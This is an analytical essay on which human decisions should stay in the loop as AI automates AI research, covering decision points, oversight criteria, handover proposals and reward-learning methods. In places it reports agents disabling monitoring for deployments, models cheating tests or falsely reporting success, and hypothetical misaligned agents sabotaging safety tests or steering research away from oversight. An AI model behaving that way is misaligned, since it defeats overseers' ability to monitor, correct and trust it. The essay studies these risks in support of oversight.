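# Which Human Decisions Must Stay in the Loop in Advanced AI Development

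## What is decided in building an AI model, and who decides

Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build an advanced AI model in stages that together take many months. Researchers decide what the next model should do better than the last. They try ideas out on small models, then commit a large amount of computing power to a training run, during which a program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model performs well. Further training shapes how the model acts. The company tests the model, uses it internally, usually sells access to it, and eventually replaces it. Many steps in this process are decision points, where someone has to make a choice before work can continue. Until a few years ago, people made practically all of these choices.

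AI systems now do much of the work between those points. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The report defines AI research automation broadly, as any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. Some observers, it reports, see this automation as the early stages of a runaway feedback loop, while others see it as closer to the arrival of the digital spreadsheet.

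Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at the job than the one before, is at the far end of that range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that does this fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, also ties the term to a process that needs no human intervention, and notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI allows a looser sense, in which the process could occur "even while people remain involved", a phrase quoted by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. The difference matters when considering which decisions people should keep. Under the strict definition, a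 company that leaves even one necessary decision with a person has not reached recursive self-improvement, but under OpenAI's it could do so with several people still giving approval.

### From first idea to retirement

If a company wants its next model to handle long software projects, someone first has to rank that aim above the alternatives and give it computing time. Toner and colleagues count this among the tasks of research scientists, who also come up with hypotheses, design experiments and interpret odd results. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and build the simulated environments in which models practise. The scientists test the idea on a small model, which takes less computing power. If the idea works, someone more senior must decide whether to repeat the experiment at full scale, which can occupy a large share of the company's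 chips for weeks.

Other staff meanwhile write down how the model should behave. Training turns all or part of that text into a reward, a score that the process pushes the model to raise. A training run produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the team picks one to build on. Testers then check it for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough.

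A company usually puts a model to work internally before any customer sees it, a step called internal deployment. This often involves agents, which are models that use tools to run code, launch experiments and start other agents. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For example, Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could tamper with the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to expose the misalignment. On this view, a company that saves its most careful decision for the public release makes that decision too late.

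Once agents are at work, people set their permissions and computing budget and decide how closely to monitor them. If things go badly enough, a person must stop a run or a whole project. Finally, the company retires the model.

Pistillo and colleagues include most of these steps in a list of consequential decisions that governments might ask companies to account for. They name Responsible Scaling Officers (executives in charge of a company's safety policy), chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees as those who make the most important ones. Titles below that rank differ between companies, so the table names kinds of people rather than job titles. The last column classifies the decisions by how reversible they are, which the list by Pistillo and colleagues does not do. It separates the order itself, which is usually easy to reverse, from its effects.

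| Decision point | Who traditionally decides | What they need to know | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Research leads, senior scientists | What holds current models back; which lines of work add danger or reduce it | It can change course, but the months are gone and neglected work stays undone |
| The next experiment | The researcher or a small team | What earlier results showed; which outcome would change the plan | Nearly always |
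| A large training run | Chief scientist or chief executive | Whether small-scale results will hold at scale; cost; what dangerous abilities may appear | It can stop the run and delete the weights, but not recover the computing |
| Written goals and reward | Researchers and policy staff; leadership approves | What behaviour the text and the score will produce in practice, including ways to score well by cheating | The text, yes; the behaviour only through more training, and only if someone notices it |
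| Which version to build on | Leads of the training team | How each checkpoint performs and misbehaves | Yes, at a price that rises with each later stage |
| Verdict on safety tests | Safety staff advise; a named officer or committee rules | What the tests miss; whether the model recognised them as tests | It can revise the verdict, but not harm from a deployment that relied on it |
| Internal deployment | Senior research and safety staff | Which systems the model could reach; how anyone would notice misuse | It can cut access quickly; changes to code, data or other models may remain |
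| Public release | Chief executive, with a safety committee | Test results, safeguards, likely misuse | It can withdraw a hosted service, though not what users did with it; it cannot recall published weights |
| Agents' permissions and computing budget | Engineering, research and security managers | What agents could do with the access, alone or together | Future access, yes; past use, not always |
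| Any weakening of monitoring | Security and safety leads | What the monitors catch now; what would go unseen | The setting, yes; the unwatched period, no |
| Pause or shutdown | Staff on duty for one run; top leadership for a project | Whether the alarm is real; what else is running | Usually, at the cost of delay |
| Retirement | Product and research leadership | Who depends on the model; whether its replacement is safer | Yes, if the company keeps the weights |

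The price of a decision is a poor guide to whether a company can reverse it. A large training run costs far more than a change to the monitoring, but the finished model harms nobody while it sits unused on a disk, provided no one steals it. A company can easily resume work after a mistaken pause, but a mistaken decision to continue may be impossible to correct, so stopping should require fewer signatures than starting.

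### Work, review, direction-setting and authorization

Pistillo and colleagues break AI development into functions that a company can hand over separately, so "human oversight" can mean several things. Work means carrying out the task, such as writing research code, filtering training data or supplying the reward signal. Review means checking proposed or completed work or behaviour for quality and for signs of harmful conduct. Direction-setting means deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving a step whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if it were wrong.

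A single training run involves all of these functions. A scientist sets the direction by choosing to test a new way of training models on long tasks. Agents write the code, and a second AI system or an engineer checks it for mistakes. The chief scientist then authorizes the use of computing power. Pistillo and colleagues find that direction-setting and authorization have been delegated to AI the least so far, though Anthropic already estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

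The functions depend on one another in ways an organisation chart doesn't show. A reviewer who finds a fault may have no power to stop anything, and an executive who authorizes a run knows mostly what the reviewers reported. Direction-setting is the easiest function to underrate, because experiments that nobody proposes never come up for review. Pistillo and colleagues imagine a misaligned agent that steers research toward model designs that are hard to monitor, or that picks safety experiments which waste time. Each choice might look reasonable and be far too small to need approval. They expect such faults to be harder to spot in high-level choices than in narrow technical tasks. That seems right, since there is no pass-or-fail test for a research priority.

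### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in an automated process come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts by itself, but an operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

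The terms apply to AI development if they describe a particular kind of action rather than a whole company. An engineer who must approve each command before an agent runs it is in the loop. One who watches for alerts and can stop the agent is on the loop. If agents filter training data and nobody checks their work, people are out of the loop for that task, even if the company's chief executive approves every release.

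Approving each action is slow. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that sessions with Claude are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. That is a strong reason to move people from in the loop to on the loop, and the move may be harmless where mistakes do little damage. But a person on the loop can have little real control. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was so limited that the supervisor was effectively out of the loop. The same objection applies if one engineer with a stop button has to watch ten thousand agents.

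### Levels of automation

The loop terms describe where the person stands, not how much of a task the AI does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a scale for that. O\*NET is the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too vague for this purpose, since the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore drew up a finer list for AI research alone, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", is divided into monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware working and keeping the public-facing service stable. They split a task when they expected AI to take over two parts of it at very different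 times.

They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's account of its own history.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer in 2021 writes code and documents by hand |
| AL1 | Helps marginally, without changing how people work | A researcher has a chatbot polish a write-up |
| AL2 | Assists; a person drives and reviews everything | An engineer asks a chatbot for a short piece of code and pastes it in |
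| AL3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction | A coding agent writes entire files; the engineer makes the calls and fits them together |
| AL4 | Leads from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | Claude traces a fault that is crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and confirms a fix in about two hours |
| AL5 | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent finds, tests and installs a speed improvement that nobody asked for (hypothetical) |

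The example for AL5 is invented because Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of AI research that the company has measured. The nearest published case is an April 2026 project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Whether this was AL4 or AL5 depends on whether those two steps count as part of the task.

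Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and warns that a list built on human workflows could miss important work if AI systems come to do research differently. An average can also mislead because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, people might remain slightly involved in most projects while AI leads every task in one line of research. Still, tasks have moved up the scale in roughly the order researchers expected. Those Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

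A more basic problem with using the scale to choose which decisions to reserve for humans is that it records what AI does, but not what happens if the AI gets it wrong. The task list includes research decisions, such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit large amounts of computing to a project, but leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly fills this gap by reporting on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing, alongside the share of research that AI performs.

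### A small experiment and a small change of settings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new set of examples makes a model better at finding bugs. She fine-tunes a copy of a small model, which means training it further, on a few thousand of these examples. If the idea is bad, the company loses an afternoon of computing and deletes the copy. Her colleagues can read the result and repeat the experiment if they doubt it. An AI agent could choose and run this experiment without being asked, and a bad choice would have little effect.

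Now suppose an engineer is tired of false alarms from the system that monitors the agents, and exempts one class of actions from monitoring. The change takes a minute, costs no money, and speeds up work the same day. An agent could make it just as easily, so AI's ability to do the task doesn't distinguish the two cases.

They differ in what the company can find out afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended only 2.5 hours after that. The monitor was working in this case; if the agent's actions had been exempt from monitoring, there might have been no flag and nothing to review. Restoring the old setting a week later would protect later work, but it would not show whether the agents had altered test code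 or started other agents in the meantime, so nobody would know which results to distrust. Agents can also make this decision without an engineer. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have themselves launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

The fine-tuning experiment is safe to delegate only while it stays small and separate. If the fine-tuned copy does well and the team builds the next model on it, that model inherits any hidden fault. And if agents choose a thousand such experiments, they are in effect setting a research programme that no person chose. A limit on how much computing agents can use without asking is one of the few controls on the total, so people need to decide that limit even when no single experiment needs their decision.

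## Arguments about which decisions to reserve for people

A reserved decision is one that a rule keeps for a named person or body, however capable AI becomes. Setting a limit on agents' computing is an example. Some reasons for reserving a decision concern the harm a mistake would do, and these weaken as AI gets more reliable. Other reasons would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake.

### Five criteria

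The most familiar criterion is severity, which reserves a decision for people if an error would do great harm or nobody could undo it. This works well for publishing a model's weights, but badly for harm that builds up gradually. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warn that in a gradual loss of human control "no single change appears catastrophic". A company could check a thousand delegations one at a time, find each of them harmless, and still end up with no staff who know how to run the laboratory. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise to do it. Reversibility can therefore mean that a company can undo a decision or that it can take back the job of making it.

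Another criterion is whether anyone would notice an error in time. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why errors are easier to notice in some kinds of research than in others. A researcher who wants a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark and soon learn whether the idea worked. Alignment research has no such score, because a company can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty in artificial settings, and have to judge how much those prove.

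Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear standards of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If nobody would notice an agent's error on such a task, a person deciding the same question may well make an undetected error too. The argument for reserving such decisions for people therefore needs another premise, perhaps that people and agents make different mistakes, or that a person in doubt is more willing to wait than an agent. The second premise is hard to believe when the person is an executive whose competitor is about to release a model.

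Some decisions also change the overseers' own power, such as weakening the monitoring, widening agents' permissions or approving a successor that will review other agents. The case for reserving these decisions for people is strong because almost every other safeguard depends on somebody still being able to see what agents do and stop them. It also doesn't require an estimate of how much harm a particular change would cause. But agents ask for access to files and tools all day long, and reserving every decision about permissions would send each request to a person. A workable version has people set limits on access and approve any increase, while agents act freely within them. People would also need to review some changes that seem to tighten supervision, since a more sensitive monitor may produce so many false alarms that its reviewers catch fewer real problems.

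Legitimacy and accountability are reasons to reserve some decisions for people whether or not an AI would make mistakes. When a decision exposes the public to risk or settles what values a widely used model will express, the people affected can reasonably want someone who will explain the choice and can lose a job over it. Liability alone doesn't seem to require a person to approve each act, since a company is answerable for what its AI agents do just as it is for its machinery. The argument therefore applies only to choices where those affected have a claim to reasons as well as compensation. It also raises the question of why a chief executive, whom the public did not choose, should decide.

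The remaining criterion is whether a decision concentrates power in a few people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that if a company needs far fewer researchers, choices about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them. An executive who wants a thousand engineers to do something reckless has to persuade them, and some will refuse or talk to a journalist. Replacing the engineers with obedient AI agents removes that obstacle. This criterion conflicts with the view that safety is the same as human control, because reserving a decision for one powerful person can concentrate power further.

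### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the criteria to the main decision points. The entries are judgments, and a company's circumstances could change several of them.

| Decision | Severe or hard to reverse? | Could an error stay hidden? | Does it weaken the overseers? | Does someone owe the public reasons? | Does it concentrate power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small experiment | No | Yes, with little harm | No | No | No |
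| Research priorities | Gradually | Yes | Yes, if work on oversight loses out | Partly | Yes |
| Large training run | Mainly money, until someone uses the model | Cost overruns show quickly; hidden faults may not | Not directly | Partly | Yes |
| Version to build on | Increasingly, with each later stage | Yes | Yes, if the model will do research or review | Seldom | Little |
| Verdict on safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model will work internally | Yes | Little |
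| Internal deployment | Yes | Yes | Often | Partly | Yes |
| Public release | Yes | Less easily, since outsiders use the model | Little | Yes | Less than keeping the model private |
| Weaker monitoring | Depends on what agents do unwatched | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if it shields insiders |
| Emergency stop | Seldom | No | No | Afterwards | Little |

Concerns about the severity of harm and about concentration of power conflict when the decision is whether to release a model publicly. Withholding a dangerous model prevents misuse by customers, but it may leave the company as the only organisation with the model's abilities. A rule that requires months of human approval for release, but lets internal use begin with an engineer's approval, would address the danger of misuse and increase the danger of concentrated power.

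Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the important tasks that people supervise badly, although research priorities look minor if severity is the only criterion. A person should at least decide how to divide computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Agents can then propose and rank projects within each share.

The criteria give little reason to bar AI from triggering an emergency stop, because a company can easily resume work after a mistaken pause. People need the power to stop anything, but that doesn't mean only they should have it. There is more reason to reserve the decision to restart a run for people, because it requires judging that the danger has passed.

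### Lists that researchers have proposed

Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to disclose their "non-delegable decisions". They suggest that a standard list might include starting costly training runs, running larger experiments, deploying models internally or externally, reducing oversight of agents, choosing which checkpoint to develop further, pausing for safety reasons, and retiring or replacing models. They also want companies to describe any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. The severity of the possible consequences explains most of the list. Reducing oversight and choosing a checkpoint are probably included because they affect how well people can supervise later development.

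Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure AI's role in decisions, but leave open whether people must make them. One of their metrics is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as those about research agendas, training runs, the division of computing between teams, and deployment. Staff would record whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A company could add these questions to its existing sign-off for a training run. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Still, the survey could reveal that a person signed off on a choice an AI had largely made, which a list of reserved decisions can't show.

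Another metric in the same paper, a permission list, shows what human approval agents need before they modify production code, start training runs, deploy models or access sensitive data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that written permissions may differ from practice because managers grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. The list also doesn't measure how reliable the agents are.

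According to Pistillo and colleagues, RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it requires. They also cite it when they propose tracking the computing, training runs and test suites that agents can use without approval. An agent that makes code run faster and an agent that designs the next model's architecture might both work unsupervised for a day, but only the second could shape how the next model works and how the company tests it. Measures of autonomy and access can therefore show where a fixed list of decisions reserved for people needs another entry, but they don't determine who should approve each decision.

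Pistillo and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both include large training runs and deployment in their proposals. Only Pistillo and colleagues explicitly include decisions to weaken oversight, which have the strongest case for being reserved by the criterion of overseers' power. Chan and colleagues count research agendas and the allocation of computing power as high-stakes decisions, whereas Pistillo and colleagues treat direction-setting as something to measure and don't list it as a reserved decision. Surprisingly, neither set of examples includes the written goals that training turns into a reward, even though those goals affect every user and an error in them can pass into later models.

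*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a conditional approach instead of a fixed list of decisions to reserve for people. Experts would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move resources toward spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless. People should still decide where the thresholds lie and whether a company has crossed one, because AI agents shouldn't make those decisions about themselves.

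### The oversight gap

Listing the powers reserved for people does not ensure that they can exercise them. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve. Capacity for oversight is distinct from the oversight achieved, since a company may have skilled reviewers and good tools but still skip the review to save money.

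Automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Researchers spend less time on routine work, so they have more time for checking. AI tools may find faults that people miss, and better models may make fewer errors. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages, which let developers write software that is more complicated than they could manage in machine code but still behaves roughly as intended.

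Automation could also widen the gap. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot faults in it, and a smaller staff has fewer reviewers, while agents produce more experiments and code to check. If progress speeds up, each decision to build the next model may bring a larger jump in capability. Chan and colleagues admit that the hours automation saves might go into still faster development instead of checking.

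These effects don't cancel out neatly, and the paper offers ways to measure them but no result. Under its definition, adding a human signature to a reserved decision increases the oversight achieved only if the person understands the proposal and can change it. A company that doubles its required approvals without adding reviewers may have the same gap or a larger one.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

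Some researchers would limit autonomy itself rather than choose which decisions to reserve for people. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users cede more control. They ranked systems by how much the software decides, with the highest level being agents that write and run their own code without human constraints. They found no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms at that level, and preferred systems that leave people some control.

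A general limit on autonomy is attractive because nobody has to predict which decisions will matter. A list of reserved decisions fails if a disastrous choice looks minor at the time and is left off. A general limit also covers small choices that add up, and outsiders may find it easier to see that a company has removed people altogether than to judge whether it reserved the right decisions for them.

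But "some control" can mean very little. A system isn't fully autonomous if one person approves a release each quarter, even if agents control everything that determines what she sees. A ban on unsupervised agents, however, would stop them from running small, reversible experiments, where supervision helps least. The benefits of unsupervised agents are also clearer than they were in early 2025, now that agents do much of the engineering at AI companies. The ban is more persuasive if it covers only particular powers, such as an agent's ability to widen its own permissions.

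### Handing over once AI has earned trust

The opposite view is that people should eventually give up most of these decisions and should plan how. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, critically describes this as the stated intention of OpenAI and Anthropic. In Piper's account, people would eventually read the results of experiments that AI conducted and review its reports.

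There is a serious safety argument for handing decisions over to AI. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, argued that people in his field should work toward replacing themselves with AI agents at least as capable and trustworthy as they are. Those agents could then handle the much harder problem of controlling far more powerful systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is cautiously hopeful about a similar aim and favours starting with empirical work, whose results people can check more easily. If AI research passes beyond human understanding, a human veto gives the final decision to the participant who understands the proposal least. Insisting on a veto could then block a necessary safety measure, or lead to a bad one being approved because the report reads well.

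Bowkis and colleagues describe a step-by-step version of the plan. People first confirm that an initial agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. That agent then helps them study the next, slightly more capable one. This work produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the new agent joins the workforce and helps assess its own successor, and people delegate a larger share of the research each time. The hope is that each agent can help assess a successor only slightly more capable than itself.

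One argument is that delegating research to AI agents could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Training agents on human approval makes their research look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to a model that it is being tested. The volume of work also pressures reviewers to hurry, and some of the agents' arguments may rest on concepts people can't follow.

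The paper's evidence from existing models is suggestive but limited. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers caught these failures, so they are not examples of undetectable errors, but they do show that looking finished is poor evidence that a result is correct. The argument about feedback is stronger. Physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. But a company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous model before later research can correct the assessment.

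*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides the best counterexample. Its researchers built agents with Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception, flattery or compliance with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a fix worked, so the agents gained nothing by persuading a human judge. This is a good reason to delegate the search for fixes once people have defined the fault and the test, but not to delegate deciding whether the test captures the fault that matters. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in a measure will spread to all the research that uses it. The choice of measure should therefore be reserved for people, though none of the proposals above includes it.

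The handover plan also requires people to decide first whether the agents have earned their trust. If agents wrote most of the evidence, whoever makes that decision faces the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. They see two possible solutions. One is to train agents on easier tasks and predict how the skill will carry over, and the other is to break a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Neither yet works reliably for judgments of this kind, so the case for full handover fails for now, but this doesn't show that the human gate works. If people can't assess the evidence either, the safer course is to delay the next model until they can.

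Even proof that an agent reasons well would not address the criteria of accountability and concentrated power. It would not give the agent standing to impose risks on the public or show whose instructions the agent follows.

### When human approval makes things less safe

Other critics accept that people have a role but think approval gates do harm. Suppose a research project takes nine days of work and one day of human review. Removing the review would save a tenth of the time. If AI does the work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days, and removing the review would more than double the speed. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that competition may push companies to delegate most software research to AI. A careful company that keeps its approval gates could lose its lead to one that has none.

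Delay can be dangerous in an emergency too. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff examine about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace they would need 100 weeks, although the company would presumably find more reviewers. If agents had to wait for a person before stopping one another, the damage could spread. A person may also reject a sound security fix, or approve a bad one because they are tired. Experiments could test whether people given a machine's recommendation form their own judgment or simply approve it.

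These points are strong arguments against requiring people to approve every action, and against requiring a person's consent to stop. They are weaker arguments against reserving for people a few decisions that already take weeks to prepare. A two-day review of a new model adds little to months of training. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes a future in which years of AI progress take months or less. A two-day review would then delay more progress, but the decision would also carry more risk, so the faster pace isn't by itself a reason to drop the review.

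*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a post on an online forum, objects to the word "bottleneck" for human involvement. It argues that if people only check finished work, removing them looks like the obvious improvement. The post calls for research on how people can guide agents during the work. People who did this would know more when they later decided whether to approve the result, but guidance takes time, and researchers still need to show that it improves the result.

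### Putting numbers on a reserved decision

The argument about delay suggests a rule: reserve a decision when the expected loss that human judgment prevents exceeds the cost of obtaining it. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposal is seriously wrong, *L* the loss if the company acts on it, and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the person catches. Delay costs *D*. The person also blocks a share *f* of good proposals, at a cost of *B* each. The rule is then to reserve the decision if

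*p* × *c* × *L* > *D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The figures below are invented.

| | Routine experiment | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the proposal is wrong (*p*) | 10% | 1% |
| Loss if it goes ahead (*L*) | $2,000 | $10 billion |
| Share of wrong proposals caught (*c*) | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected loss prevented** | **$100** | **$50 million** |
| Cost of delay (*D*) | $300 | $20 million |
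| Cost of blocking 5% of good proposals | $9 (*B* = $200) | about $5 million (*B* = $100 million) |
| **Total cost of human approval** | **$309** | **about $25 million** |
| Result | Delegate | Reserve |

Under the rule, people would delegate the decision about the experiment, even though the agent is ten times more likely to be wrong about it. So far the rule matches common sense.

The answer for the release, however, depends on figures that nobody has. If the agent's error rate were 0.2% instead of 1%, human approval would prevent only $10 million of expected loss and would no longer be worth its cost. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a company would need about 1,500 consecutive independent releases without a serious error. At one release a week, that would take nearly 29 years, and the agent would have changed many times by then.

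The catch rate, meaning the share of errors missed by earlier checks that the person catches, is just as uncertain. If she reads a summary by an AI reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the agent, she might catch only 5% of them, which reduces the benefit to $5 million. The formula then favours letting the agent decide, though the person's failure to catch errors is hardly evidence that the agent is safe. The formula is flawed because it compares only approval by a person with approval by an agent, and leaves out the option of waiting until someone can judge the proposal properly.

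Correlated errors do even more damage. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rest on one unproven assumption about how models behave. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes every test, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.02%. If the tests all share one weakness, so that a model that passes one passes the rest, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still 11%. The company sees the same ten passes in both cases, but with the release figures above, a reviewer who catches half the errors would prevent about $1.2 million of expected loss in the first case and $556 million in the second.

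Correlation between errors also matters for routine experiments. A thousand experiments with a 10% error rate contain 100 wrong results on average, whether or not the errors are related. Unrelated errors can usually be found by comparison with the sound results, but errors that all come from one faulty measure are consistent with each other, and the company may use the wrong conclusion to train its next model. The loss is then far more than 100 wasted experiments at $2,000 each.

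The result also depends on who does the calculation. The company bears the cost of delay, but much of the loss from a bad release falls on other people. If the company counted only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, the expected loss prevented would drop to $5 million, and under the rule it would delegate the decision.

For small experiments, a company can fix many of these problems by having people check a random sample, working out the real error rate and varying the measures it uses. For a release or a decision to weaken monitoring, it can't gather enough cases in time. The argument for requiring human authorization of those decisions therefore has to rest mainly on preserving the ability to intervene and on giving the public someone who must answer for the choice. Neither reason depends on knowing *p*.

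## Training methods that replace human judgments with AI feedback and self-correction

During training, a model produces far more answers than people could read, so developers have to decide where to use human judgment. In 2017 people compared a system's behaviour one pair of video clips at a time. By 2022 a short list of written principles could replace some of these human comparisons, and by 2026 one agent could rewrite another's code for eight days while a fixed rule determined which versions to keep. At each step people gave up particular judgments, and each one they still make affects much more of the result.

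### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a high score. This works well in a video game, but nobody can write a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the score from people instead. Their program showed a contractor two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and the contractor picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these picks, and the robot trained to earn a high score from the reward model. Each comparison took three to five seconds. A whole task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

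The reward model gives each output a number, *r*, and turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this penalty small:

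−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other))

The human label only determines which output counts as "preferred". Suppose the reward model gives output *a* a reward 2 higher than output *b*. If the contractor also picks *a*, the penalty is 0.13 and training changes the reward model little. If she picks *b*, the penalty is 2.13, and training lowers the reward for *a* and raises it for *b*. She never sets a reward herself or sees most of the behaviour that the reward model later scores.

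Even in 2017, human raters didn't choose which video clips to compare. The program trained several reward models and sent the raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues found that this selection method made the results worse on some tasks.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, so a single ranking could supply up to 36 comparisons. The comparison data covered 33,000 prompts. The final stage of training used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's, even when the new model was more than 100 times smaller.

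Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a single label is weak evidence that an answer is better. The instructions mattered more than any one ranking. The researchers told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They acknowledge that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

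### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic removed people from the comparisons about harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi if a user asked. They had the model criticise its own answer against a written principle, then rewrite it to remove the fault. The model repeated this four times for each prompt, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

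In the next stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model read both, together with a principle, and estimated how likely each was to be less harmful. These estimates replaced the human label in the formula. If the feedback model gives *a* an 80% chance, the penalty is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the case where *a* is preferred and 20% on the case where *b* is. The rest of the training worked as before.

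This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm without human labels. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke bad answers. They also made more than 18,000 comparisons between finished models, and rated the models trained on AI feedback at least as harmless as those trained on human feedback.

The only remaining human input on harm was 16 principles and a few worked examples. Each principle governed an average of about 11,400 comparisons, so a badly worded one can skew far more labels than a careless contractor would, and all in the same direction. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc for research, and say that a wider group should rewrite them.

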